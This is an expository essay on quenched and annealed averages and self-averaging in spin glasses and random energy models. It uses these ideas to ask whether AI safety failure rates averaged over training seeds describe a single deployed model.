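# Quenched and annealed averages in disordered systems, and whether safety results averaged over training seeds describe the deployed model

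## The question, and the physics needed to ask it

Quenched and annealed averages are two ways of averaging over the randomness in a physical system, such as the random positions of impurities in a metal. Physicists distinguish them because they usually calculate averages over many samples, while an experiment has only one. Research on the safety of AI models has a similar difficulty. A training recipe is everything in a training procedure except its random choices: the data, architecture, hyperparameters and stages. Each run of the recipe gives a different model, and users get only one of those models.

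Suppose a paper reports a failure rate of 3%, averaged over five training runs. A training run is one execution of the recipe and produces one set of weights, the numbers a network computes with. A model's failure rate is the probability that it behaves unsafely on a prompt drawn from a stated set. If the developer releases one model, what can we infer about it from the 3% average?

It depends on how far apart the five rates were. If they were 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2%, then 3% describes whichever model the developer released well. But if four of the runs fail on 0.5% of prompts and the fifth on 13%, the mean is still 3% and none of the five models has a failure rate close to that. The deployed model then has a four in five chance of failing a sixth as often as the mean, and a one in five chance of failing more than four times as often.

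Studies of this shape exist. For *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers trained five models for each pairing of a base model with a dataset, changed only the random seed between them, and averaged the five scores on SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests. (They also plotted the lowest and highest of the five, which a bare mean would have hidden.)

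Anderson (1977) gave the physicist's version of the worry in a Nobel lecture on electrons in disordered materials: "no real atom is an average atom". Anderson added that nobody does an experiment on an ensemble of samples, so one needs the probability distribution of a quantity, not its average. That is sometimes too pessimistic. For many quantities, the average over samples describes a single large sample extremely well, and physicists understand fairly well which quantities those are.

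### A magnet with random couplings

The standard example is copper with a little manganese dissolved in it. Each manganese atom carries a small magnetic moment, called a spin. Two spins interact through the electrons of the surrounding copper. The sign of the interaction oscillates with the distance between them, so at some distances the energy is lower when the spins are parallel, and at others when they point in opposite directions. Since the manganese atoms sit at random places, the interactions are random in sign and strength.

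Edwards and Anderson (1975), in *Theory of spin glasses*, proposed the model from which most later theory descends. They treated the spins as arrows. The version now in common use is simpler, with N spins on a regular lattice, each spin sᵢ equal to +1 or −1, and a random number Jᵢⱼ, the coupling, for each pair of neighbours. The energy of a state is

E = −Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ,

summed over neighbouring pairs. A positive coupling lowers the energy when its two spins agree, a negative one when they differ.

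The temperature T sets how strongly the system concentrates in its low-energy states. In units where Boltzmann's constant is 1, each state has a statistical weight exp(−E/T), and the partition function Z is the sum of these weights over all 2ᴺ states. Dividing a state's weight by Z gives its probability. The free energy is F = −T ln Z, and its derivatives give the average energy, the magnetization and most other quantities that physicists measure. F grows in proportion to N, like the mass of the sample, while Z grows exponentially in N, and much of what follows depends on this difference.

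All of these quantities depend on the couplings, which stay fixed during an experiment. According to Cugliandolo (2026), in *Theory of Disordered Systems*, a spin flips much faster than an experiment lasts, and the experiment ends long before the atoms have diffused anywhere. Randomness that is set when the sample forms and stays fixed during observation is called quenched disorder. Two pieces of alloy made to the same specification have different couplings and so, in principle, different properties. Castellani and Cavagna, in *Spin-Glass Theory for Pedestrians*, point out that this would be a disaster if it were true of every property, because we want a theory of spin glasses in general, not of one particular piece of metal.

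### Two averages

Write mean(…) for an average over the random couplings. There are two obvious ways to get one free energy out of many samples:

F_quenched = −T · mean(ln Z)

F_annealed = −T · ln mean(Z)

We find the quenched average by computing each sample's free energy and then averaging over the disorder. For the annealed average, we average Z over the disorder before taking the logarithm.

Each formula describes a real physical situation. Charbonneau (2017), in *Lecture Notes on the Statistical Mechanics of Disordered Systems*, imagines mixing non-magnetic impurities into a melt of magnetic ions and letting it crystallize. In the annealed case, the melt cools slowly enough for the impurities to stay in thermal equilibrium with the spins. They settle where the energy is low, so a correct calculation has to sum over their positions as well as over the spins. In the quenched case, which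 applies to actual solids, the impurities move so little that equilibrium would take longer than anyone can wait, so the calculation treats their positions as fixed. *Non-equilibrium physics* (2023), a review, reduces the choice to comparing the time the disorder needs to relax with the duration of the experiment. The terms come from metalworking, where annealing means cooling metal slowly and quenching means plunging it into cold water.

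The lecture notes *Disordered systems* show how the annealed formula goes wrong for a quenched material. The formula uses mean(Z), the partition function of a different system where the couplings fluctuate as freely as the spins. When cooled, that system can reach very low energies through combinations of couplings that independent random draws would almost never produce. The annealed formula therefore describes these rare samples, whose Z is large enough to dominate the mean.

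Disorder can count as annealed even if it doesn't move. Bhattacharjee (2018), in *Directed polymers and Randomness*, considers a long chain molecule in a medium with a fixed random energy at every point. If one end of the chain is pinned, the disorder is quenched. If both ends are free, the chain can drift until it finds the most favourable region of the medium, and Bhattacharjee treats this as effectively the annealed case.

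The annealed free energy is never greater than the quenched one. Because the logarithm is concave, the mean of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the mean (Jensen's inequality), and multiplying by −T reverses the inequality. Theorists still often compute the annealed free energy because it is far easier, and it is a useful lower bound on the quenched one. *Statistical physics of inference* (2015) identifies the same inequality as the basis of the "first moment method" in computer science. Castellani and Cavagna add that the annealed answer may be correct at high temperature, where the disorder hardly matters, but is normally wrong at low temperature.

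A plain mean of five failure rates contains no logarithm, so neither formula applies directly, but the order of operations still matters. Take the lopsided recipe, with four runs at 0.5% and one at 13%, and ask how likely a user is to send 100 independently drawn prompts without seeing a failure. The 3% mean would give the right answer, 0.97¹⁰⁰ or about 5%, if the service picked one of the five models at random for every prompt, but no service does this. A deployed model uses the same weights for every prompt, so if the developer picked the run at random, the answer is the average of the five models' separate probabilities of no failure, about 48%.

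### Self-averaging

Physicists call a quantity self-averaging if one large sample is enough to measure it. To make this precise, take a quantity X, which could be the energy or the magnetization, and follow the procedure of Wiseman and Domany (1995), in *Lack of Self-Averaging in Critical Disordered Systems*. Prepare many samples of the same size. Watch each one for long enough that its thermal fluctuations average out, which leaves one value of X per sample. Then compare the values across samples through the relative variance

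R = (mean(X²) − mean(X)²) / mean(X)².

X is self-averaging if R goes to zero as N grows. The distribution of X across samples then narrows around its mean, so the mean matches the typical value, which is the value found in almost every large sample. If the distribution keeps two separate peaks however large N gets, X is not self-averaging, and Castellani and Cavagna call its average a very poor indicator of the physical values.

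The same formula works for a handful of training runs, although a value computed from five runs doesn't show how R changes with size. For the rates between 2.8 and 3.2%, R is about 0.002. For the lopsided recipe, mean(X²) is 34 and mean(X)² is 9, in squared percentage points, so R is about 2.8. Because R divides by the squared mean, it can be large for a very low failure rate even when the runs differ by a fraction of a percentage point.

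Bhattacharjee gives the usual classification, which depends on how fast R falls as N grows. If R falls as 1/N, X is strongly self-averaging. If it falls as a slower power, N to the −p with p between 0 and 1, X is weakly self-averaging. If R tends to a constant above zero, X is not self-averaging. The relative spread between samples is the square root of R, so making the samples a hundred times larger shrinks the spread tenfold in the strong case, about threefold in the weak case with p = ½, and not at all when R is constant. Wiseman and Domany point out that larger systems therefore need fewer samples for the same accuracy if R falls with size, but if it does not, they need just as many, and each takes more computation to simulate.

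### Why sums over blocks self-average

Wiseman and Domany credit Robert Brout with the argument for why many quantities self-average. Suppose we divide a large sample into n blocks, each much larger than the range of the interactions and much smaller than the whole. The free energy of the sample is the sum of the free energies of the blocks, plus a contribution from the surfaces where blocks touch. For a block of side ℓ in three dimensions, the surface grows as ℓ² and the volume as ℓ³, so the surface contribution is negligible for large blocks. The rest is a sum of n nearly independent random numbers, since each block has its own couplings.

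The central limit theorem applies to such sums if the variance of a single block is finite. The mean and variance of the sum both grow as n, so R, the variance divided by the squared mean, falls as n/n² = 1/n. When the block size is fixed, n is proportional to N, so a large sample in effect contains an ensemble of small ones, and R falls as 1/N. This is called strong self-averaging.

The argument holds only if the blocks are nearly independent, which short-range interactions alone do not guarantee. Spins influence their neighbours, which influence theirs, and the distance over which the resulting correlations persist is called the correlation length, ξ. Blocks smaller than ξ are not independent. The doctoral thesis *Rugged free-energy landscapes in disordered spin systems* (2011) therefore gives R as proportional to (ξ/L)ᴰ for a sample of side L in D dimensions, which is the inverse of the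 number of blocks of side ξ that fit in the sample. At a critical point, the temperature of a continuous phase transition, ξ grows to the size of the sample and the argument fails.

It also fails, at any temperature, for quantities that are not sums. If the free energies of the blocks add, their partition functions multiply. The relative variance R of a product of n independent factors, each with relative variance r, satisfies 1 + R = (1 + r)ⁿ. With r = 0.1 and 100 blocks, R for the partition function Z is nearly 14,000, while R for the free energy is a hundredth of its value for one block. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) states more generally that Z is usually not self-averaging, because it fluctuates exponentially with N, whereas its logarithm tends to be. This is also why the quenched and annealed averages differ. Bhattacharjee expands the logarithm around mean(Z) and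 finds that, to leading order, the gap between ln mean(Z) and mean(ln Z) is half the relative variance of Z. If that variance stays small, the annealed average is a good approximation to the quenched one.

Self-averaging is therefore a property of a particular quantity rather than of a system. Large pieces of the same alloy agree in their free energy per spin but differ in their partition functions. At low temperature they also differ in the average direction of any one spin, which depends on the couplings around it. Even ordinary bulk quantities in the same system can differ in whether they self-average. In one random magnet at its critical point, Wiseman and Domany found that the energy was weakly self-averaging and the magnetization apparently not self-averaging at all.

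A benchmark score looks like a promising candidate because it is also a sum, in this case over prompts. If random differences between training runs affected each prompt's result almost independently, a score over thousands of prompts would come out nearly the same in every run, even though the runs disagreed about individual prompts. But if one such difference shifts the results on many prompts together, adding more prompts does not bring the runs' scores any closer. The definition of a failure rate does not determine which case holds, so finding out takes several training runs.

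### Three kinds of seed

Papers that average over runs usually say they average "over seeds". A seed is the number from which a computer generates a sequence of random choices, and a language model involves such choices at three stages.

Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the network learns to predict text. Post-training is the shorter second stage, in which it learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) varied the seeds of the two stages separately. Their pretraining seed sets the network's initial weights and the order of the training data, and their post-training seed sets only the order of the post-training examples. Changing either seed produces a model with different weights. Keeping both the same does not guarantee the same model, because a seed does not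 fully determine a training run. When Chang and colleagues repeated a pretraining run with the same seed, small nondeterministic effects in the processors were enough to produce a model that broke on noticeably different prompts.

A sampling seed is used only when the finished model answers. The model computes a probability for each possible next word, or piece of a word, and the software draws one at random. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is, and it enters the formula just as T enters exp(−E/T). The weights stay fixed, but the behavior can still vary. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the rate at which answers flipped between refusing and complying averaged 19.4% at temperature 1. This variation corresponds to thermal fluctuation in a single magnet, and the remedy for both is a longer measurement. For a model, that means drawing more answers to each prompt.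 Chang and colleagues drew 20 answers to every prompt from every model.

"3%, averaged over five seeds" can therefore mean three things. If the seeds are sampling seeds, the average measures one model more precisely but doesn't show how much models differ. If they are post-training seeds, the average covers five models that may all come from the same pretraining run. The average includes the randomness of the whole recipe only if the seeds are pretraining seeds.

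The scores also mix training noise with sampling noise. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* tries to separate them by testing every model at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable word, and again at 0.7. It attributes any spread at temperature 0 to the training seed alone. That is probably a little too strong, since *The Instability of Safety* reports a flip rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 with the weights unchanged.

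## Two solvable models in which the mean misdescribes the typical sample

For most disordered systems, nobody can compute the quenched average exactly, so it is hard to tell how far off the annealed average is. This section covers two models simple enough to compute both. The first is a chain of spins with random couplings, which takes a few lines of algebra to solve. The second, the random energy model, has a phase transition, and below the transition temperature some quantities differ from sample to sample however large the samples are.

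### A chain with random bonds

In a row of N + 1 spins with free ends, each spin is coupled only to its neighbours. The N couplings Jᵢ, or bonds, are drawn independently from one distribution, and the energy is E = −Σ Jᵢ sᵢ sᵢ₊₁.

Cugliandolo solves this chain by a change of variables. Define σᵢ = sᵢ sᵢ₊₁, which is +1 if the two neighbours agree and −1 if they differ. The first spin and the N values of σ together fix every other spin, and since the chain has no loops, the σs can take any combination of values. We can therefore sum over each σ separately. Bond i contributes exp(Jᵢ/T) + exp(−Jᵢ/T), which is 2cosh(Jᵢ/T), and the two choices for the first spin contribute a factor of 2:

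Z = 2 · 2cosh(J₁/T) · 2cosh(J₂/T) · … · 2cosh(J_N/T)

ln Z = ln 2 + Σ ln(2cosh(Jᵢ/T))

Z is a product of independent factors, one per bond, so ln Z is a sum of independent terms. The block argument therefore applies to ln Z with single bonds as the blocks and no surface terms to neglect, which means the free energy self-averages even though Z does not.

Suppose the chain has 100 bonds, and each J/T is 0 or 2 with equal probability. A bond with J/T = 0 is in effect missing and multiplies Z by 2. A bond with J/T = 2 multiplies Z by 2cosh(2), about 7.524. A typical chain has about 50 of each, so its Z is close to 2 × 3.879¹⁰⁰, where 3.879 is the geometric mean of the two factors. The mean of Z depends on their arithmetic mean, 4.762, because the mean of a product of independent numbers is the product of their means. The mean of Z is therefore 2 × 4.762¹⁰⁰, about 8 × 10⁸ times the typical value.

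A chain needs at least 66 strong bonds for its Z to reach this mean, and only about one chain in a thousand has that many. Chains that just reach the mean contribute little to it. Those that contribute most are much rarer than one in a thousand, so the average Z of a thousand chains is usually less than a fiftieth of the true mean.

We can work out what those chains look like. In the mean of Z, each kind of bond counts in proportion to its factor, so the share of strong bonds is 7.524/(7.524 + 2), or 79%. About two chains in a billion have 79 or more strong bonds. But a chain with 79 has a Z some 5 × 10¹⁶ times the typical one, which more than makes up for its rarity. (One training run in five supplied most of the 3% failure rate in the lopsided recipe for the same reason, on a far smaller scale.)

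The 79% share of strong bonds in the annealed average also changes with temperature. It falls to 61% at twice the temperature, where J/T for a strong bond is 1, and rises to 96% at half the temperature. A real chain keeps the bonds it was made with, about half of them strong, at every temperature. The lecture notes *The quenched free energy and replicas* describe the annealed average in general as the behavior of a system whose couplings are atypical and depend on temperature.

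### Jensen's inequality and the size of the error

The annealed free energy is too low here, as Jensen's inequality implies. For a single bond, the mean of ln 2 and ln(7.524) is 1.356, while the logarithm of the mean factor, 4.762, is 1.561. The two values would be equal only if every bond had the same factor.

For the chain, the annealed free energy per bond is −1.561 T and the quenched one is −1.356 T, so a factor of 8 × 10⁸ in Z corresponds to a 15% error in the free energy. Both free energies are sums over bonds, so the gap per bond is the same for a hundred bonds as for a million. The variation between chains, however, shrinks with length. The relative spread of ln Z falls from about 5% at 100 bonds to 0.05% at a million, where the annealed value is about 300 standard deviations from the typical one.

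Raising the temperature tenfold, so that J/T is 0 or 0.2, reduces the gap per bond from 0.2 to about 0.00005 (in units of T). For 100 bonds, the mean of Z then exceeds the typical value by only half a percent.

*Disordered systems* estimates the gap more quickly by treating ln Z as a Gaussian variable with mean Nμ and variance Nσ². The typical Z is then exp(Nμ) and the mean is exp(N(μ + σ²/2)), so their ratio grows exponentially with N whenever σ is not zero. In our chain σ² is 0.439, which predicts a gap of 0.219 per bond, close to the exact value of 0.205. Over 100 bonds, however, this small error compounds, and the predicted ratio of 3 × 10⁹ is four times too large. The central limit theorem is accurate near the middle of the distribution, but the mean of Z depends on chains almost six standard deviations away, where a Gaussian fitted to ordinary samples is unreliable. These chains are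 so rare that the mean is also hard to measure by sampling.

### The random energy model

In the chain, the annealed average becomes gradually less accurate as the temperature falls. In *The Random Energy Model*, Derrida (1980) solved a model in which the annealed average is exact down to a specific temperature and wrong below it.

The model has 2ᴺ states, like a system of N spins. In an ordinary spin glass we would draw the couplings at random and compute the energy of each state from them. Derrida skipped the couplings and drew the energies themselves, each one independently from the same Gaussian distribution,

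P(E) = exp(−E²/(NJ²)) / √(πNJ²),

where J is now a fixed number that sets the energy scale. One sample is one list of 2ᴺ energies, and the list stays fixed while the system moves between states, so the disorder is quenched.

In the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, a spin glass in which every spin interacts with every other, the energy of any given state also has this Gaussian distribution. But states that differ in only a few spins have similar energies in that model, and Derrida neglected this correlation. Despite this crude approximation, his estimates of the lowest energy of spin glasses with short-range interactions were within 10% of the true values.

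To solve the model, count the levels. The mean number of levels per unit of energy is

n(E) = 2ᴺ P(E) ≈ exp(N ln 2 − E²/(NJ²)),

leaving out a prefactor that matters little for large N. The exponent is zero at E = ±E₀, with E₀ = NJ√(ln 2), or about 0.83 NJ. Between these two energies n(E) is exponentially large. The actual count in one sample then differs from n(E) only by about its square root, so practically all samples agree. Outside them n(E) is exponentially small, and practically all samples have no levels at all. With N = 100, the mean number of levels per interval of width J is about 10¹⁸ near E = −50J and about 5 × 10⁻⁷ near E = −90J. In other words, around one sample in two million has a level near −90J, and the mean number of levels there describes none of them.

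The entropy of a typical sample, meaning the logarithm of its number of levels near energy E, is therefore S(E) = N ln 2 − E²/(NJ²), and this curve ends at E = −E₀.

Now let the system reach equilibrium at temperature T. Lower levels have larger statistical weights, exp(−E/T), but there are fewer of them. The product of number and weight is largest where dS/dE = 1/T, which gives

E = −NJ²/(2T).

As the sample cools, this energy falls, until it reaches −E₀ at

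Tc = J/(2√(ln 2)) ≈ 0.60 J.

Below Tc the formula requires energy levels that the sample doesn't have, so the system stays at the bottom of its energy range. The energy per spin stops changing, and the specific heat drops abruptly to zero. Derrida describes the system as frozen, and Tc is the freezing temperature.

### Where the two averages part

The annealed average needs no counting. All 2ᴺ energies have the same distribution, so mean(Z) is 2ᴺ times the mean of exp(−E/T), which for this Gaussian is exp(NJ²/(4T²)). Hence at every temperature

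F_annealed = −N (T ln 2 + J²/(4T)).

For the quenched average we take the energy and entropy of a typical sample and compute E − TS. Above Tc this gives the same expression. Below Tc the entropy per spin is zero and the energy is −E₀, so

F_quenched = −NJ√(ln 2).

Derrida's counting argument was informal, but *On the existence of thermodynamics for the random energy model* (1984) proved that the free energy per spin converges at every temperature, in a sense strong enough to imply self-averaging.

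The table compares the two, with energies per spin in units of J. Its last column gives the energy of the levels that contribute most to the mean of Z.

| Temperature | Quenched free energy | Annealed free energy | Levels that dominate mean(Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2Tc | −1.041 | −1.041 | −0.416 |
| Tc | −0.833 | −0.833 | −0.833 |
| Tc/2 | −0.833 | −1.041 | −1.665 |

At half the freezing temperature the annealed free energy is exactly 25% too low. The error comes from levels twice as far below zero as the lowest level in a typical sample. Putting their energy into n(E) gives an average of 2⁻³ᴺ such levels per sample, or about one in every 8ᴺ samples. Even for N = 20, where each sample has about a million levels, we would need about 10¹⁸ samples to find one. Such a level contributes 256ᴺ to Z in the sample that has it, and dividing by 8ᴺ gives the mean of Z, 32ᴺ. In a typical sample Z is about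 16ᴺ, so for 100 spins the mean is larger than the typical value by a factor of order 10³⁰.

The annealed formula gives an entropy, −dF/dT, of N(ln 2 − J²/(4T²)), which is negative below Tc. A system with discrete states cannot have negative entropy, so we can tell that the annealed average has failed without computing the quenched one. This check doesn't catch the error in every model. In the chain, the annealed entropy is still positive when the free energy is 15% off.

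In this model, the relative variance of Z can be large even where the annealed free energy per spin is correct. Derrida found that the mean of Zⁿ changes its behavior at the temperature √n · Tc. For n = 2 this is about 1.41 Tc, and below it the relative variance of Z grows exponentially with N. Between Tc and 1.41 Tc, rare samples dominate the mean of Z² but not the mean of Z, and the annealed free energy per spin is still correct. A small relative variance is therefore enough to justify the annealed average, as Bhattacharjee's expansion indicates, but it isn't necessary. The full expansion is no use in this model because, as Derrida points out, it diverges at any temperature, since every temperature is below √n · Tc for large enough n.

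In both models, we can correct the annealed average by excluding the atypical samples by hand. *Equilibrium Ensemble Approach to Disordered Systems I* traces the systematic version of this method to Morita, who started from the annealed approximation and improved it by adding constraints on how the disorder may vary. For the chain, one constraint is enough. Chains with exactly 50 strong bonds all have the same Z, so averaging Z over only those chains gives the typical value. In the random energy model, it is enough to ignore levels below −E₀ before averaging. In harder models, we don't know beforehand which constraints to impose.

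### How a few states share the weight

In the random energy model, the correct average of the free energy describes the typical sample, but some other properties of the same samples have no average that describes the typical case.

Below Tc, a handful of states share most of the probability, even though the energy per spin equals that of the lowest level. Near the bottom of the range, the density of levels rises as exp(s/Tc), where s is the height above −E₀. The gaps between the lowest few levels are therefore comparable to Tc, whatever the size of the sample, and the statistical weights of these levels are comparable to one another.

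Let W be the probability of one state, exp(−E/T)/Z, and define

Y = Σ W²,

summed over all the states of one sample. Y is the chance that two independent looks at the same sample, each at equilibrium, find it in the same state. If one state has all the probability, Y is 1. If k states share it equally, Y is 1/k. Above Tc, where exponentially many states matter, Y goes to zero.

Malatesta (2025), in *The Random Energy Model*, derives the average number of states with each weight. Write m for T/Tc. The number of levels rises with height as exp(s/Tc) while their weights fall as exp(−s/T), so the number of states with a small weight near w is proportional to w to the power −1 − m. Large weights need a correction, because a state's own contribution is part of the Z that we divide by. With the condition that the weights add up to 1, the density of states with weight w is

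w⁻¹⁻ᵐ (1 − w)ᵐ⁻¹ / (Γ(m) Γ(1 − m)),

where Γ is the gamma function, the extension of the factorial to non-integers. Multiplying by w² and integrating from 0 to 1 gives the mean of Y,

mean(Y) = 1 − T/Tc.

At half the freezing temperature, the mean of Y is one half, the value for two equally likely states, but few samples look like that. At most one state can have more than half the probability, so a state with that much must be the largest, and the density above gives its distribution directly (Derrida and Flyvbjerg, 1987, *Statistical properties of randomly broken objects and of multivalley structures*). Integrating the density shows that one state has more than half the probability in 64% of samples. In 21% of samples one state has more than nine tenths, so Y is above 0.81. In the 36% where no state reaches a half, Y is below 0.5.

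These differences do not shrink as the samples grow. Derrida and Toulouse (1985), in *Sample to sample fluctuations in the random energy model*, calculated the distribution of Y exactly. Theorists had predicted such fluctuations for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model shortly before, but by the replica method, which involved steps that nobody could then justify. Derrida and Toulouse obtained the same fluctuations without it. In the notation of Derrida and Mottishaw (2024), in *Generalizations of Parisi's replica symmetry breaking and overlaps in random energy models*, the second moment is

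mean(Y²) = (1 − m)(3 − 2m)/3,

and subtracting the square of the mean leaves

variance(Y) = m(1 − m)/3.

The relative variance R does not depend on the number of spins N. At half the freezing temperature Tc, the mean is 0.5 and the variance is 1/12, so the standard deviation is 0.29 and R is 1/3. At 0.9 Tc, the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.17, so R is 3. Close to zero temperature, R becomes small because the lowest state has nearly all the probability in almost every sample.

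For large samples, the mean of Y approaches 1 − T/Tc, but Y in a single sample need not be near that value. Malatesta's summary mistakenly gives 1 − T/Tc as the limit of Y itself.

The free energy of these same samples self-averages even better than the block argument predicts. Derrida and Mottishaw also give the moments of Z in the frozen phase, which imply that at half the freezing temperature ln Z has a standard deviation of about 2.2 between samples at any large size, while ln Z itself grows as 2.8 N. The relative variance of the free energy therefore falls as 1/N², faster than the 1/N of a sum over independent blocks. Two large samples can agree in free energy per spin to many decimal places even though one spends nearly all its time in a single state and the other divides its time among several.

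This is because Y depends on the few lowest levels, and adding spins doesn't increase their number. *From random walks to spin glasses* (Derrida, 1997) relates this to sums of random numbers with heavy tails. Suppose we add many independent positive numbers whose probability density falls off as x to the power −1 − m, with m between 0 and 1. Their mean and variance are infinite, so the central limit theorem does not apply to their sum. However many we add, the largest term remains a finite fraction of the total, and that fraction varies from one repetition to the next. Below freezing, the terms exp(−E/T) that make up Z have this kind of tail, with m = T/Tc, and the moments of Y in the two problems are identical.

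The effect also occurs in systems without a temperature. Derrida's 1997 lecture includes a system of M configurations with a fixed random rule that sends each configuration to another. Applying the rule repeatedly from any configuration eventually leads to a cycle, and the configurations that reach the same cycle form a group. If W is the fraction of configurations in one group, the mean of Y for large M is 2/3 and the mean of Y² is 52/105. The standard deviation is therefore about 0.23, again independent of size, so two random rules can divide the same number of configurations quite differently.

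### When the disorder does adapt

We would measure the annealed free energy if the chain's bonds could switch between missing and strong during the experiment, with both kinds equally likely in the absence of spins. At equilibrium, 79% of the bonds would then be strong.

Foini and Kurchan (2021), in *Annealed averages in spin and matrix models*, study what annealed systems do when they cool. The couplings adjust to one arrangement of the spins, which Foini and Kurchan call a self-planted state, and give it an unusually low energy. The clearest case is the Edwards-Anderson model on a three-dimensional lattice with couplings of +1 or −1. When the signs of the couplings can adapt, the energy is lowest when each coupling equals the product of the two spins it joins. Relabelling which direction counts as up for each spin turns this system into an ordinary ferromagnet. An annealed spin glass at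 low temperature is therefore hardly a spin glass, and it would be a poor guide to a quenched one.

Foini and Kurchan also simulated two separate sets of 500 spins that shared one set of adaptable couplings. At first the couplings supported a different low-energy arrangement for each set. After a while they supported only one, and the two sets ended up in the same state or in exact mirror images of each other.

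Packings of spheres of different sizes are another example. If each sphere can change size freely, it expands as far as its neighbours allow, and the resulting packing has very different statistics from one in which the sizes are fixed.

Couplings can also change slowly while the spins move fast. Derrida mentioned in a 1997 lecture that theorists treat this case using the mean of Zⁿ, where n is nonzero and in general not a whole number. The annealed average corresponds to n = 1, and the quenched average to the limit as n goes to zero.

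Foini and Kurchan were motivated by a static problem, finding the probability distribution of a single entry of a large random matrix. The entry depends on the matrix's eigenvalues and eigenvectors, both of which are random. A quenched calculation would hold the eigenvalues at their typical values and average only over the eigenvectors, which puts a strict upper limit on how large the entry can be. The true distribution has no such limit, because a very few matrices have one eigenvalue far outside the usual range. A calculation has to include those matrices to get the probability of an extreme entry right, and the annealed average includes them.

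## The Sherrington-Kirkpatrick spin glass

The random energy model leaves out the similarity in energy between states that differ in only a few spins. In 1975 David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick proposed a model that includes this similarity and can still be solved. Giorgio Parisi found the solution in 1979, and Panchenko (2007), in *On differentiability of the Parisi formula*, credits its proof to Michel Talagrand, following a breakthrough by Francesco Guerra.

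All large samples of this model have the same free energy per spin. Below a certain temperature, though, samples differ in how similar their likely states are to one another, and these differences do not shrink as the samples grow.

### The model and the overlap

Every pair among the N spins has its own coupling Jᵢⱼ, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The energy is

E = −(1/√N) Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ,

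summed over all N(N − 1)/2 pairs. The factor 1/√N keeps the energy proportional to N even though the number of pairs grows as N².

The mean of Z depends only on the distribution of a single state's energy, which for large N is the same as in the random energy model with J = 1. Both models therefore have the annealed free energy −N(T ln 2 + 1/(4T)). *Fluctuations and thermodynamic variables in mean field spin glass models* (Guerra, 1992) proved that in large samples the annealed and quenched free energies per spin agree down to T = 1. Below T = 1 the annealed value is wrong, whereas in the random energy model it stays correct down to T = 0.60.

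To compare two states s and s′ of the same sample, physicists use their overlap,

q = (1/N) Σ sᵢ s′ᵢ.

The overlap q is 1 if the two states are identical, 0 if they agree on half the spins, and −1 if they differ on every spin. To measure it in a simulation, we run two copies of the system, called replicas, with the same couplings but independent thermal noise, and record q at many moments. The histogram of these values is the sample's overlap distribution, P_J(q), where J is the full set of couplings. It is symmetric about zero because flipping every spin leaves the energy unchanged.

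Above T = 1, the histogram of every large sample shrinks to a single peak at zero. Below T = 1, the likely states fall into separate groups, called valleys or pure states. Two states in the same valley have an overlap close to a value q_EA, which is the same in almost every sample. States from different valleys have smaller overlaps, which give further peaks between −q_EA and q_EA. *Ordering and Broken Symmetry in Short-Ranged Spin Glasses* describes how the positions and heights of these inner peaks change from sample to sample, no matter how large N is. Averaging over samples smears the inner peaks into a continuous curve that looks like none of the individual histograms.

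### Self-averaging without blocks

Every spin interacts with every other in this model, so the interactions between blocks are not negligible and the block argument cannot explain why the free energy F self-averages. Petritis's *Equilibrium statistical mechanics of frustrated spin glasses* (1994) sketches a proof without blocks. If we change one coupling slightly, F changes at a rate equal to the thermal average of sᵢsⱼ divided by √N, up to a sign. That average lies between −1 and 1, so one coupling contributes at most about 1/N to the variance of F. There are about N²/2 independent couplings, which limits the variance to about N/2 and the standard deviation to about √(N/2), while F grows as N.

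Guerra (1995), in *About the overlap distribution in mean field spin glass models*, gives a slightly sharper bound: the variance of the free energy per spin is at most mean(q²)/(2N), apart from smaller terms. For 10,000 spins, the standard deviation is therefore at most about 0.007. Petritis quotes a theorem that the free energy per spin differs from its mean by z or more with probability at most 2exp(−z²N/5). For a million spins and z = 0.01, this bound is about four in a billion.

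This argument does not apply to the overlap distribution, because the weight of a valley depends on its total free energy. Suppose a different draw of the couplings lowers the free energy of one valley by T relative to the others. The change per spin is only T/N, which is negligible in a large sample, but the valley's weight relative to the others grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The same holds for the lowest levels of the random energy model.

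### Pastur and Shcherbina's argument

Sherrington and Kirkpatrick calculated the quenched free energy by the replica method. They worked out the mean of Zⁿ for whole numbers n and continued the result to n = 0. For whole n, Zⁿ is the partition function of n replicas with the same couplings, and its mean depends on the overlaps between them. Since the replicas are interchangeable, Sherrington and Kirkpatrick assumed that every pair has the same overlap q. The free energy per spin is then

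F/N = −(1 − q)²/(4T) − T · mean(ln(2cosh(√q z/T))),

where z is a Gaussian random number with mean 0 and variance 1, and q solves q = mean(tanh²(√q z/T)). (The equation for q in Petritis's survey has misprints.)

The entropy per spin from this formula approaches −1/(2π), about −0.16, as the temperature falls to zero. A negative entropy is impossible here, as in the random energy model, so the formula must be wrong at low temperature.

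Parisi's solution drops the assumption of equal overlaps. It divides the replicas into groups, and each group into smaller groups, with larger overlaps inside a group than between groups. A function then replaces the single number q. Physicists call this replica symmetry breaking and interpret it as a sign of many valleys arranged in a hierarchy. For years they had no proof of it, and the method's limit n → 0 is still hard to interpret.

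In 1991 Pastur and Shcherbina showed that samples differ without relying on Parisi's solution. They proved that if a certain order parameter self-averaged, the 1975 formula would be correct. Since the formula is wrong at low temperature, the order parameter cannot self-average there.

Guerra's 1995 paper reaches the same conclusion by more elementary steps. For each sample, let M² be the thermal average of q², taken over all pairs of states. This is the order parameter, one number per sample. Guerra then uses two quantities that cannot be negative: the thermal variance of the energy within a sample, and the variance between samples of their average energies. Both can be written as averages of products of overlaps among up to four replicas, and combining them gives

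total variance of q² ≤ 3 × (variance of M² between samples),

apart from a term that vanishes as 1/N. The total variance on the left covers all pairs of states in all samples.

M² differs between samples, even when N is large. If it self-averaged, the right-hand side would go to zero as N grows, and so would the left-hand side. Then q² would have the same value for every pair of states in every large sample, as Sherrington and Kirkpatrick assumed. Their formula would follow, but it gives a negative entropy, which is impossible for this model.

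The entropy argument rules out the 1975 solution only at temperatures low enough to make the formula's entropy negative, and just below T = 1 the entropy is still positive. Panchenko cites a 2002 proof by Toninelli that the solution fails everywhere below T = 1, which is the whole low-temperature phase.

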